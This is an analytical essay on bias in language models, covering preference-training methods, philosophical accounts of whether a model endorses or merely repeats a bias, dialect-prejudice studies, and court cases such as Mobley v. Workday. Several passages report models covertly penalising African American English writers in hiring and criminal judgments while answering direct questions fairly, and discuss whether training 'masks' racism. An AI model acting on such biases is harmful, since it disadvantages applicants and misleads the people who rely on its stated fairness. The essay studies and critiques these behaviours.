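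Resnik's claim about the three statements is also less certain than it sounds. Human writing includes complaints from women doctors whom people take for nurses, and learning to predict these complaints could teach a model which assumptions people object to. Resnik admits he has not proved that models fail to learn the distinction. He accepts that they can describe it, but replies that a model may make fair statements and still have an underlying bias. He also limits his argument to general-purpose models pretrained on huge, largely unselected collections of text, so it might not apply to a model trained on more carefully chosen text.

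Resnik doesn't think unavoidable bias would excuse developers. Although it is unfair to blame people for failing to do the impossible, a company can change its design or put safety ahead of speed and market share. His argument may even imply that developers and deployers are more responsible for how people use the models. A manufacturer that can't make a ladder safe on ice can still warn people not to use it there. Similarly, a developer that can't remove every prejudice from its model can advise customers not to rank job applicants with it. A logistics company that knows such models are biased then has less excuse for trusting one with its hiring.

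### Methods that protect minority preferences

Xiao and colleagues propose a training method that removes the amplification in the first example. Instead of penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point, the developer rewards it for varying its answers:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term lowers the value of an answer the more often the model already gives it. In the best solution, each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so a 60 to 40 split among raters becomes a 60 to 40 split in the model's answers, whatever the starting model was like. In practice this version has trouble producing natural language, so Xiao and colleagues apply it only to answers that are reasonably probable under the starting model, which allows earlier training to influence the result again. In experiments with two small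 models, their measure of the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model was 29 and 41 percent lower than with the standard method.

Exact matching preserves minority opinions, including prejudice against minorities. If 10 percent of raters prefer the welfare guess about the Romanian neighbor, the model gives it to one user in ten. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, the standard method would produce it less than once in three billion answers. Matching also relies on the fitted scores, so it does not correct the second example, where the model would give the stereotyped answer 51 percent of the time, the fair one 38 percent and the refusal 11 percent.

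Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that is better at finding disagreement. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting the ratings. They tested it on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels to distinguish the two. In one version, the answers themselves could explain 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77 percent for harmlessness, but only 53 percent for the two together.

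A developer can then judge each answer cautiously, by the low end of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. The best cautious version did so 13 percent of the time and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness.

This kind of caution could backfire in the neighbor example. Forty percent of raters ranked the fair answer last and 60 percent ranked the refusal last, so nobody ranked the stereotyped answer last. If the rankings reflect how strongly people feel, a rule that avoids whatever some raters hate would choose the stereotype. The developer has to find out why the raters disagree and decide whether the minority has a need that the majority overlooked, like the students who need the Pell Grant, or a prejudice that the model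 should not adopt. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend examining such cases before release. A developer that finds the disagreement this way and still trains on the ratings can't later say it didn't know about it.

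## Whether a trained model endorses its biases or only repeats them

A chatbot will usually say no if asked whether people who write in African American English make worse forklift drivers. A model that screens job applicants might give the same answer and still rank an applicant who writes in that dialect too low for an interview. If a human recruiter did this, her colleagues might wonder whether she was lying, fooling herself, or sincerely opposed to a prejudice that affected her anyway. It is less clear what the possible explanations are for a model.

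A model endorses a bias if it holds the biased attitude as its own, and merely reproduces it if it passes on a pattern learned from others. Altehenger and colleagues think a system can be blameworthy for indifference without endorsing anything, while Keshet thinks no language model could own an attitude at all. For anyone who accepts neither view, it matters whether the ranking expressed something like the model's own attitude or only repeated other people's.

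### What endorsing a bias could mean

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both want the drug and take it. One wishes that this desire did not move him, while the other is content that it does and so has made the desire his own. Similarly, a recruiter would endorse her bias if she noticed that dialect was affecting her decisions and approved.

For a model to endorse a bias in this sense, it would have to detect that dialect was affecting its rankings, evaluate that influence and approve of it, and the approval would have to affect what it did next. Saying that it approves is not enough, because if the company asks the model whether it is happy with its ranking, "yes" may just be the most natural way to continue the conversation. An investigator could instead show several models their own rankings of matching letters in different dialects and ask whether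 they stood by the difference. If the models that approved kept the dialect penalty in later rankings and those that disapproved dropped it, that would be evidence that their approval or disapproval affected how they ranked.

T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith put less weight on reflection. Roughly, they think an attitude belongs to someone if it depends on her judgments about what counts as a reason. Smith's example is a person who forgets a close friend's birthday. She didn't decide to forget, and may be horrified, but forgetting can still reflect a judgment that the day wasn't very important. A recruiter could likewise treat dialect as a reason against an applicant and be ashamed to discover it.

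A model that endorsed a bias in this sense would weigh dialect in connection with other considerations. It might penalize the dialect more for a proofreading job than for a driving job, and drop the penalty if told that the employee would never have to write anything. That pattern could be reasonable, but a penalty that grew when the job involved handling cash would be hard to explain unless the model was treating dialect as a sign of dishonesty. A penalty that stayed the same for every job, whatever the model was told, would look more like a reflex.

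One could also say that an attitude is an agent's own if it is a stable disposition that guides conduct, whatever the agent thinks of it. To count as the model's own, the penalty would have to appear in job applications, school essays and loan requests, on repeated runs, and even when the company had not given the model a role to play. This criterion is the easiest to test, but it may be too easy to satisfy. A spam filter that always blocks messages in Romanian also has a stable disposition, but nobody thinks it has an attitude toward Romanians. Defenders of this account would need to add that the disposition must work together with something like beliefs or goals.

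On any of these accounts, a model can produce prejudiced text without endorsing it. It might write lines for a bigoted landlord in a play, summarize a racist pamphlet for a historian, or list common stereotypes for a psychology student. In the warehouse case, by contrast, nobody asked for prejudice. That alone doesn't make the prejudice the model's own, since people also hum songs they dislike unprompted.

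### People who reject their own biases

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem in people. In the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts words and faces by pressing one of two keys, and a computer measures how fast she does it. Many people who reject racism are quicker when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a long dispute about what the test measures. Psychologists traditionally thought it revealed hidden personal attitudes. A newer view is that it measures associations people absorb automatically from things that often occur together around them, whatever they believe. Language models learn in a quite similar way during pretraining.

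In *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, Holroyd responds to the philosopher Jennifer Saul, who argues that we shouldn't blame a person for a bias that she is completely unaware of and that comes solely from living in a sexist culture. Saul adds that even after the person learns she is probably biased, she can't immediately control the bias.

Holroyd distinguishes having a biased association from letting it influence one's judgment. A person's culture may fully explain the association, but her values seem to affect how much it influences her. In experiments by Patricia Devine and colleagues, people who considered it important in itself to avoid prejudice showed less bias than people who were also worried about what others would think. Holroyd also denies that responsibility requires direct control. Nobody can play the piano well just by deciding to, but people can practice, so they are responsible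 for how well they play.

Holroyd doesn't think rejecting a bias is enough to excuse someone. Frankfurt's followers treat identifying with a motive as sufficient for responsibility but not necessary, so someone who doesn't identify with her bias might be responsible for it on other grounds. If that is right, a chatbot's statement that all dialects are equal can't settle whether it is responsible for a biased ranking. Joshua Glasgow goes further in a chapter summarized in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Implicit Bias and Philosophy, Volume 2*. He argues that being alienated from one's motive excuses the unwilling addict more than someone who acts on an implicit racial bias, because the biased act does more harm to relationships in the moral community.

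Neil Levy is more willing to excuse people. He calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements" because they respond to some reasons but not others. In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, he warns that our intuitions about them are unreliable because we tend to imagine ordinary unconscious beliefs instead. In his blog post *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, he describes control as a systematic sensitivity to reasons. A great tennis player adjusts to the surface and the weather, often unknowingly, and still controls her shots. A man whose implicit attitudes lead him to choose a less qualified man over a better qualified woman is not sensitive in this way to the facts that make his choice sexist. Levy concludes that the man lacks the control he would need to be responsible for the sexism.

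A man who openly believes that women can't lead is also insensitive to a female candidate's qualifications, but hardly anyone would excuse him. Levy could reply that the open sexist's belief is properly connected with the rest of what he thinks. But ordinary beliefs, such as belief in a conspiracy theory, can be patchy too. In *A Patchier Picture Still*, Stammers (2017) challenges Levy's distinction between patchy endorsements and beliefs.

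In *Three Studies That No Moral Philosopher Should Ignore*, Zheng proposes holding people accountable for implicit biases by giving them a share of the work of compensating victims and changing policies, whether or not they deserve blame. Zheng prefers this to deciding whether the biases reflect on the people who have them, partly because implicit bias depends so much on the situation that it is hard to attribute to a fixed character trait. In one experiment Zheng describes, white women showed more racial bias when they expected to supervise a Black partner than when they expected the partner to supervise them.

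Zheng's proposal would suit the logistics company, which can apologize to the applicant and change its hiring process without knowing whether the model endorsed the penalty. But someone deciding whether to give the model more authority, such as the power to dismiss workers, would still want to know whether the penalty was an isolated pattern or part of how the model evaluates people generally.

### Biases that nothing represents

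Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias*, argues that a bias may involve no prejudiced thought, so looking for one may not reveal whether the bias is endorsed. Johnson imagines three people who each conclude that their elderly colleague Jan will have trouble joining a Zoom interview. The first openly believes that elderly people are bad with computers. The second says she believes that elderly people are as good with computers as anyone else, and can't explain why she offered to help. The third never considers Jan's age, but bases the conclusion on Jan's trust in Fox News, whose viewers have a median age of 65.

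An unconscious stereotype could explain what the second colleague did, but Johnson shows that it isn't needed. A simple program can store examples of people's ages and whether they were good with computers. To classify a new person, it finds the five stored people closest to her in age and goes with the majority. If most of the older people in the examples were bad with computers, the program will classify Jan as bad with computers too. The stereotype comes from how the examples are distributed and isn't written in any line of the code. Johnson calls such biases "truly implicit" and thinks people can have them as well.

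A language model could be biased in the same way, for example by penalizing a dialect without having any internal state that means something like "people who write this way are lazy". An investigator who looked for such a state and found none could not conclude that the model was fair.

Such a bias could still be a stable disposition, because dispositions don't depend on how a system stores information. Frankfurt's account could apply once somebody pointed out the pattern, since the model would then have something to approve or reject. The account based on reasons is harder to apply. Jan's second colleague moves from "Jan is elderly" to "Jan needs help" without any thought that connects them. Someone who says she still judged age to be a reason is treating the move itself as the judgment, and would have to say the same about the program with five neighbors.

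The third colleague illustrates what Johnson calls the Proxy Problem. If programmers stop a system from using race, it can use something that correlates with race, such as a zip code. Even if the logistics company had every cover note rewritten in standard English, the model might still rank Black applicants lower because they tended to live farther from the warehouse. If models can be sincere at all, it could sincerely defend the rule that people with long commutes quit sooner. It would then endorse a rule that produces a biased result without endorsing any judgment about race. Johnson adds that discouraging proxies can make predictions less accurate, because past injustice has shaped many of the best available indicators.

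### What human feedback changed

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared what models said about Black people with how they judged speakers of African American English. The researchers adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. They showed tweets in African American English or standard English to 12 versions of five models and measured which adjectives the models were likely to use for the author. One set of tweets consisted of pairs with the same meaning, one in each dialect. The prompts never mentioned race.

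When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4's five strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Its strongest associations with people who wrote in African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 69 percent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62 percent of those who wrote in standard English.

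To find out what human feedback contributed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. They rated how favorable each model's strongest associations were, from −2 to 2:

| What the model responded to | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A direct question about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

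The improvement in the first row was large. The small change in the second could easily be chance.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to mask their racism. The version published in *Nature*, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), likewise describes preference training as obscuring a racism that models keep "on a deeper level". These claims go beyond the data. A person who masks her racism knows roughly what she is hiding and when to hide it, but the same figures would result if raters had seen many answers about race and few that involved dialect, so that training changed only the first kind. Hofmann and colleagues themselves offer a similar explanation, that developers removed open racism because they knew about it and took no steps against dialect prejudice. The gap also widened because the direct answers improved,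 and the comparison covers only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica's post on a statistics blog, suggests that training after pretraining mainly changes how a model responds to inputs like those in the new data. A very different prompt can bring back associations from pretraining. If so, the model has learned different responses to different prompts, and nothing has made those responses consistent, so the polite answer isn't hiding the model's real opinion.

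More recent experiments mostly fit this explanation. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate matching tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and laziness. The models favored standard English, and the gap grew when they were given both versions side by side, as they would be when ranking job applicants. Other versions of Llama did not show this increase consistently.

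Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, which Kondapally and colleagues describe as contrary to the earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues. But the earlier work had asked about a racial group, and a model can learn to describe African Americans favorably without learning to respond as carefully when a prompt names a dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues also trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced several of the gaps when the models rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over when they compared tweets side by side. A person who had come to see dialect as irrelevant to intelligence would probably ignore it both when judging one letter and when comparing two. The training seems to have changed certain ratings without giving the models a general judgment about what counts as a reason.

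In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) studied how two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, treat their users. The models refused more requests when a user stated that he was Black, and almost none when the instructions were in African American English. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training has made the models sensitive to words that explicitly name an identity. They used a language model to help write the dialect prompts and made the dialect features deliberately obvious, so real speakers might get different results.

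The gap between direct and indirect tests isn't universal. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares questions that name a person's social group with questions that only hint at it. When a question gave too little information to answer, all eight open-weight models were more biased if it only hinted at the group. Three closed models showed almost no bias when the question named the group, or when it only hinted at the group but gave enough information to answer.

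### Word lists, and time to reason

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the Implicit Association Test into a written task in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. In a typical prompt, the model has to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each word in a list that includes "wedding", "salary" and "office". They tested eight preference-trained models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found consistent bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. On an ordinary bias test, GPT-4 had correctly answered in 98 percent of cases that it didn't have enough information. Yet in one run of the new test, it wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones.

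The word task is weak evidence of endorsement because it gives the model only associations to go on. Someone who strongly opposes sexism might also write "Julia" after "wedding" because she guessed it was the expected answer, which would be closer to quoting a stereotype than to believing it.

Bai and colleagues therefore added decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Across such tasks, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high with a completely stereotyped word list as with a balanced one. The researchers put both tasks in the same prompt to measure this, so the word list itself may have influenced the decision. Still, somebody might follow a hiring recommendation, which makes it harder to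 dismiss than a word list.

When asked to check its own answers for bias, GPT-4 mostly failed to find any. In those cases it neither endorsed nor rejected the bias in Frankfurt's sense, because an agent has to notice a motive before it can do either.

The indirect tests also don't show that a model has an unconscious mind. Bai and colleagues say that measuring something indirectly doesn't show whether it is conscious, in people or in models. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) makes a similar point about research on language models, where "implicit" and "explicit" mainly describe how the researcher asked.

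Apsel and Jones used the same word task to test whether models give less biased answers when they reason first. They scored each answer by how closely it followed the stereotype. With words about careers and families, the formula is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{career words given to Ben}}{\text{all career words}}+\frac{\text{family words given to Julia}}{\text{all family words}}-1$$

A completely stereotyped answer scores 1, an even split scores 0, and a completely reversed one scores −1. The averages for 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs of each, were as follows:

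| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Bias fell by more than two-thirds for GPT and Claude and hardly changed for the others. The Claude result is more informative because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in a single model, Claude Opus 4.1, whereas for GPT they had to compare two models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

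To check whether reasoning weakens every association that a model has learned from text, Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words like "cause" and "restore". Neither word is good or bad in itself, but people usually write about causing damage and restoring health. Reasoning didn't reduce these associations in any of the models. The researchers suggest that, where reasoning helped, it brought in values that developers had emphasized in training, and that developers don't train models to treat words like "cause" fairly.

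If that is correct, Claude's stated opposition to stereotypes had some effect on what it did, at least when it had time to reason. Apsel and Jones think the values might shape the answer from the beginning, or the model might start with a stereotyped answer and then suppress it. A person who has to suppress stereotyped answers can still be sincerely opposed to prejudice.

A model may also recognize a famous psychological test once it has time to reason. The biggest improvements were for well-known stereotypes, such as those linking race with guilt and women with family life, while associations with skin tone and body weight barely changed. Apsel and Jones think this may be because words like "dark" and "fat" have many uses unrelated to people. They accept that reasoning models may just do better on this particular task. An investigator could find out more by having Claude rank ordinary job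 applications with and without reasoning, since these wouldn't look like a test.

### Judging other people's prejudice

Companies increasingly use language models to judge whether texts are biased, so Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement*, tested them as judges. They gave models 2,457 prejudiced texts and asked what kind of person would find each one acceptable. In a separate task, they asked who would find it unacceptable. The prompts contained no information about any such person, so the researchers counted "unknown" as the only justified answer. A model's score is the average number of characteristics, such as sex or religion, that it attributed to the imagined person:

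$$\text{score}=\alpha\times\mu$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of texts for which the model described somebody, and $\mu$ is the average number of characteristics in those descriptions.

On the question of who would accept a text, reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 1.76 to 1.42 but raised GPT-5.1's from 3.55 to 5.33. GPT-5.1's score rose because its descriptions grew from about 3.6 characteristics to 6.4, even though the share of texts for which it described somebody fell from 98 percent to 83 percent.

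A high score may not reflect prejudice. If someone has written that women are too emotional to lead, guessing that a man would agree is unsupported, but it doesn't obviously treat anyone worse. The scores may also reflect a tendency to be helpful. When the researchers stressed that "unknown" was a valid answer, scores fell substantially for GPT-5.1, although most models still described people.

Some of the answers are hard to explain as opinions. The models named Muslims in 44 percent of their descriptions of who would accept a text attacking Muslims and, in a separate task, in 73 percent of their descriptions of who would reject such texts. A prejudiced person might believe either that Muslims accept insults to Islam or that they are especially quick to reject them, but it would be odd to believe both. Mothilal and colleagues, who deny that language models literally hold beliefs, think that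 the name of the group triggers the answer in such cases. The inconsistency is good evidence of repetition, because a model that had judged what counts as a reason to reject the text should have given more consistent answers.

### Which attitude belongs to the model

A model's biased ranking is not clearly better evidence of its real attitude than its fair-minded answers are. The ranking is an action, but answering questions is most of what a chatbot does. If it tells thousands of users a day that no dialect is inferior, it is hard to see why this should count as less of an action than a ranking. Nor is the bias the model's real attitude just because it came first, in pretraining, and the fair answers came later, just as someone who grew up among racists and changed her mind at twenty is not secretly a racist because of the order in which she learned things.

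One could instead favor the stated attitude, as people often do with each other. If someone who says she opposes dialect discrimination rejects three good applicants because of how they write, her friends can point this out, and she will probably feel some pressure to reconsider. Her statement counts as her view partly because it affects what she does next. If a model's statement has no effect on its rankings, there is much less reason to treat the statement as the model's view.

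Levy thinks explicit beliefs have a special connection with responsibility because they unify an agent. Vierkant and Hardt, in *Explicit Reasons, Implicit Stereotypes and the Effortful Control of the Mind*, reply that implicit biases can unify an agent too. Either way, we would have to find out whether a model's explicit or implicit attitudes shape more of its behavior, and the answer may differ between models. In the word task, the values Claude Opus 4.1 had learned in training seemed to affect its choices once it could reason, while reasoning made almost no difference to Llama 3.3's choices.

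The logistics company could test this by asking the model whether dialect should matter, having it rank some applications, and then showing it the dialect penalty in its ranking. The model would probably apologize and correct the list. The company could then start a new conversation and give it different applications without mentioning dialect. If the penalty returned, the correction had applied only to the first conversation. Frankfurt's unwilling addict remembers from one day to the next that he wants to quit, but a model without memory of earlier conversations would have to discover and reject its bias again in each new one.

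There is fairly good evidence that the models in these experiments have biased dispositions that recur across many prompts. There is much less evidence that they consistently treat group membership as a reason, and hardly any that they approve of their biases on reflection. Some may have no single attitude toward the dialect. People can be inconsistent too, but they usually have to deal with their inconsistencies, while a model may never have to reconcile its own.

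### Whether endorsement produced by training counts

Developers can try to give a model values that it applies everywhere. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which explains values to the model instead of only listing rules. This could matter for bias because a model trained on a rule against considering dialect in hiring could follow it perfectly and still give lower marks to school essays that quote the dialect. An explanation would add that the way people write often depends on where they grew up, which is a poor reason to think less of them. Someone who understood this would not need a separate rule for essays.

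Explanations supply reasons, so they suit Scanlon and Smith's kind of endorsement better than rules do. To test whether a model takes them up as reasons, a developer could train one copy on a rule and another on an explanation of it, then compare the two on dialects and tasks that neither text mentions. If the second copy was fairer to someone who wrote a loan application in Appalachian English, the explanation would have taught it something more general than the rule did.

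Asking the model whether it agrees with its constitution would be much less informative. The developer trained it on the document, so it would probably say yes whether or not it had understood the text.

But an attitude can be someone's own even if other people instilled it. Travis, the taxi driver, would be ruthless whatever had made him so. One difference between a good upbringing and indoctrination is that a well-brought-up child can eventually use what she has learned to criticize her parents. Similarly, a model's endorsement would be more convincing if the model could use the reasons in its constitution to criticize its developer. It might object, for instance, that an instruction to reward "professional" wording conflicts with what the constitution says about fairness. Such objections wouldn't be conclusive, because a developer could train a model to produce them too.

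If a model did endorse fairness in this fuller sense and still ranked the warehouse applicant low, its bias would be more like the unwilling addict's craving than a bigot's opinion. That might change how we judge the model, but the applicant would still have missed out on an interview.

If endorsement produced by training counts when a model's values are good, it also counts when they are bad. A developer could write a document arguing that employers should distrust people who write in a certain dialect, and train a model until it applied the argument to new cases and defended it against objections. Such a model would endorse its bias about as fully as any model could, and its developer could hardly claim that it was only repeating text from the internet.

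## Whom courts and the public hold to account

A language model is not a person in law, so the rejected applicant can't sue it, and a court can only decide which people or companies are liable for the ranking. Véliz and others worry that treating a system as responsible would let those people and companies avoid blame. A company might argue in court that its software acted on its own. It might also benefit without making that argument, if the public directed its anger at the software.

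### An airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. The airline refused to pay, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

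In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

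The airline's argument would have been weak even if Rivers had compared the chatbot to a person. Employers usually have to pay for damage their workers cause on the job, as with the delivery driver who backed into a fence. To avoid paying, Air Canada would have needed to show that the chatbot was more like an independent business, and it is hard to see who would have owned that business.

The decision is about false information, not discrimination, and it does not bind other courts. It does not depend on how the chatbot was trained.

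### Laws that rule out blaming the machine

California has banned this kind of argument. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, people or companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by saying that it caused the harm autonomously. The law, known as AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In the warehouse case, it would apply to both the developer and the logistics company.

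Assemblywoman Maggy Krell justified AB 316 by citing cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The law is not specifically about discrimination, but its general wording seems broad enough to cover a claim by a rejected job applicant.

The law removes one excuse but does not make anyone liable, so the applicant would still need a legal claim, such as one for discrimination. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer could therefore argue that it could not have foreseen a dialect penalty. That argument, like Matthias's about learning machines, is weak when researchers have already published evidence of the bias.

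Since October 1, 2026, a Connecticut law, S.B. 5, has barred employers from defending themselves against a discrimination complaint by pointing to their use of an automated decision tool, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. A court may, however, consider evidence that the employer tested for bias or made similar efforts to prevent it. If the logistics company had compared rankings of cover notes in two dialects before using the model, it could offer that comparison as evidence. It would be in a much worse position if the comparison had revealed the penalty and it had used the model anyway.

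### Discrimination by intent and by effect

An American employer that rejects a woman because she is Black is liable for disparate treatment, which requires an intent to discriminate. An employer that rejects everyone below a certain height may be liable for disparate impact regardless of its intent, because the rule excludes more women than men. In Britain and the European Union, the corresponding terms are direct and indirect discrimination.

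Disparate impact seems the more promising claim in the warehouse case, since neither company meant to disadvantage anyone. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, the applicant would first have to show that a particular practice caused a racial disparity. The company could answer that the practice was related to the job and necessary for its business. Even then, she could win by showing that the company had refused an equally good practice that would cause less disparity.

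The company would struggle to show that forklift drivers need to write cover notes in standard English. The harder part for the applicant may be proving the disparity, because Title VII protects people from racial discrimination and does not mention dialect. Suppose that 400 white and 400 Black applicants are equally qualified, and that 100 of the Black applicants write in African American English. The company interviews 30 percent of those who write in standard English and 15 percent of those who don't:

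| Applicants | Number | Interviews | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, standard English | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Black, standard English | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Black, African American English | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| All Black applicants | 400 | 105 | 26.25% |

The model has halved the chances of everyone who writes in the dialect. But the selection rate for all Black applicants is still 87.5 percent of the rate for white applicants. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of disparate impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically significant, but chance alone would produce a racial gap at least this large about one time in four. Comparing the same applicants by dialect instead of race makes the penalty obvious. The applicant's lawyers would therefore do better to identify the model's treatment of dialect as the practice they are challenging,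 and then show that it burdens Black applicants in particular.

### Direct discrimination without intent

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that using an algorithm can be direct discrimination under British and EU law, even if nobody intended to discriminate. They dispute the common assumption that algorithmic bias is mostly indirect discrimination.

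English law does not require a bad motive for direct discrimination. In *James v. Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim for free. Mr. James and his wife were both 61, so only he had to pay. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated against him, because its rule depended on a criterion that itself treated men and women differently.

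On this reasoning, a court can examine the criterion an algorithm applies without first identifying a prejudiced person. If a screening model marked down any application that mentioned pregnancy, its user could be directly discriminating against women, even if the model had learned the pattern without being given it and never received information about anyone's sex. The classification matters because an employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its practice was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. That defense generally isn't available for direct discrimination, though there are some exceptions, such as age discrimination.

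Dialect is a less straightforward case. Many Black people don't write in African American English, and some people who do aren't Black, so dialect doesn't match race as pension age matched sex. A British court might well treat a penalty for a comparable dialect as indirect discrimination. The case for direct discrimination would be stronger if tests suggested that the model was inferring race from dialect, for instance if it penalized a note in standard English just as heavily when the applicant mentioned belonging to a Black students' association.

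Under this approach, a court asks which criterion affected the applicant's treatment, then holds the employer responsible for using a system that applied it. The court does not have to decide whether the model endorses anything. This is sensible because an investigator can test for the criterion by changing the applications, while it may be impossible to establish the model's attitude.

### Mobley v. Workday

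The most important American case so far is against Workday, which sells screening software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that he was unsuccessful every time and was often rejected within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Title VII applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. Mobley argued that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday and that this made Workday their agent. The alleged agent was the company, so he was not asking the court to hold software responsible.

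In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. She reasoned that, as Mobley described it, the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria mechanically. Chang also notes Lin's observation that the federal discrimination statutes do not distinguish between delegating a task to an automated agent and delegating it to a live one.

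In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join his age discrimination claim against Workday. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday maintained that it did not recommend anyone. Judge Lin replied that taking part in a decision includes more than automatically rejecting people. Although the applicants might have different qualifications and employers might weigh the scores differently, all the applicants alleged that Workday's recommendations had made them compete on an unequal footing.

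The same order mentions an allegation that somewhat resembles the problem of prejudiced raters. Mobley claimed that another tool, Workday Assessment Connector, could observe that an employer disfavored members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday's lawyers said that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI. The case does not depend on whether the allegation is true, because a disparate-impact claim requires an unjustified effect, however the software learned to produce it.

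Workday has since lost several attempts to end or narrow the case. In March 2026 Judge Lin held that job applicants, not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal law against age discrimination. HR Dive (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts have reached the opposite conclusion. In June she allowed claims under California law, including claims by people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because the applicants alleged that Workday ran its screening from California. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Workday argued that it could not be liable if the employer wasn't, and she answered that under California law an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age-discrimination question.

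None of these rulings establishes that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Judge Lin was mostly deciding whether the applicants' allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim. Workday denies the allegations, and told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That would be a good answer to a charge of intentional discrimination, but it doesn't settle a disparate-impact claim, since software can disadvantage a group through a proxy. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor, alleges that employment gaps and medical leave can reveal an illness.

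The applicants now have to produce evidence. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to allow further groups for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of these people. It also says the applicants' expert did not analyze age, because the data from Workday's side contained no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

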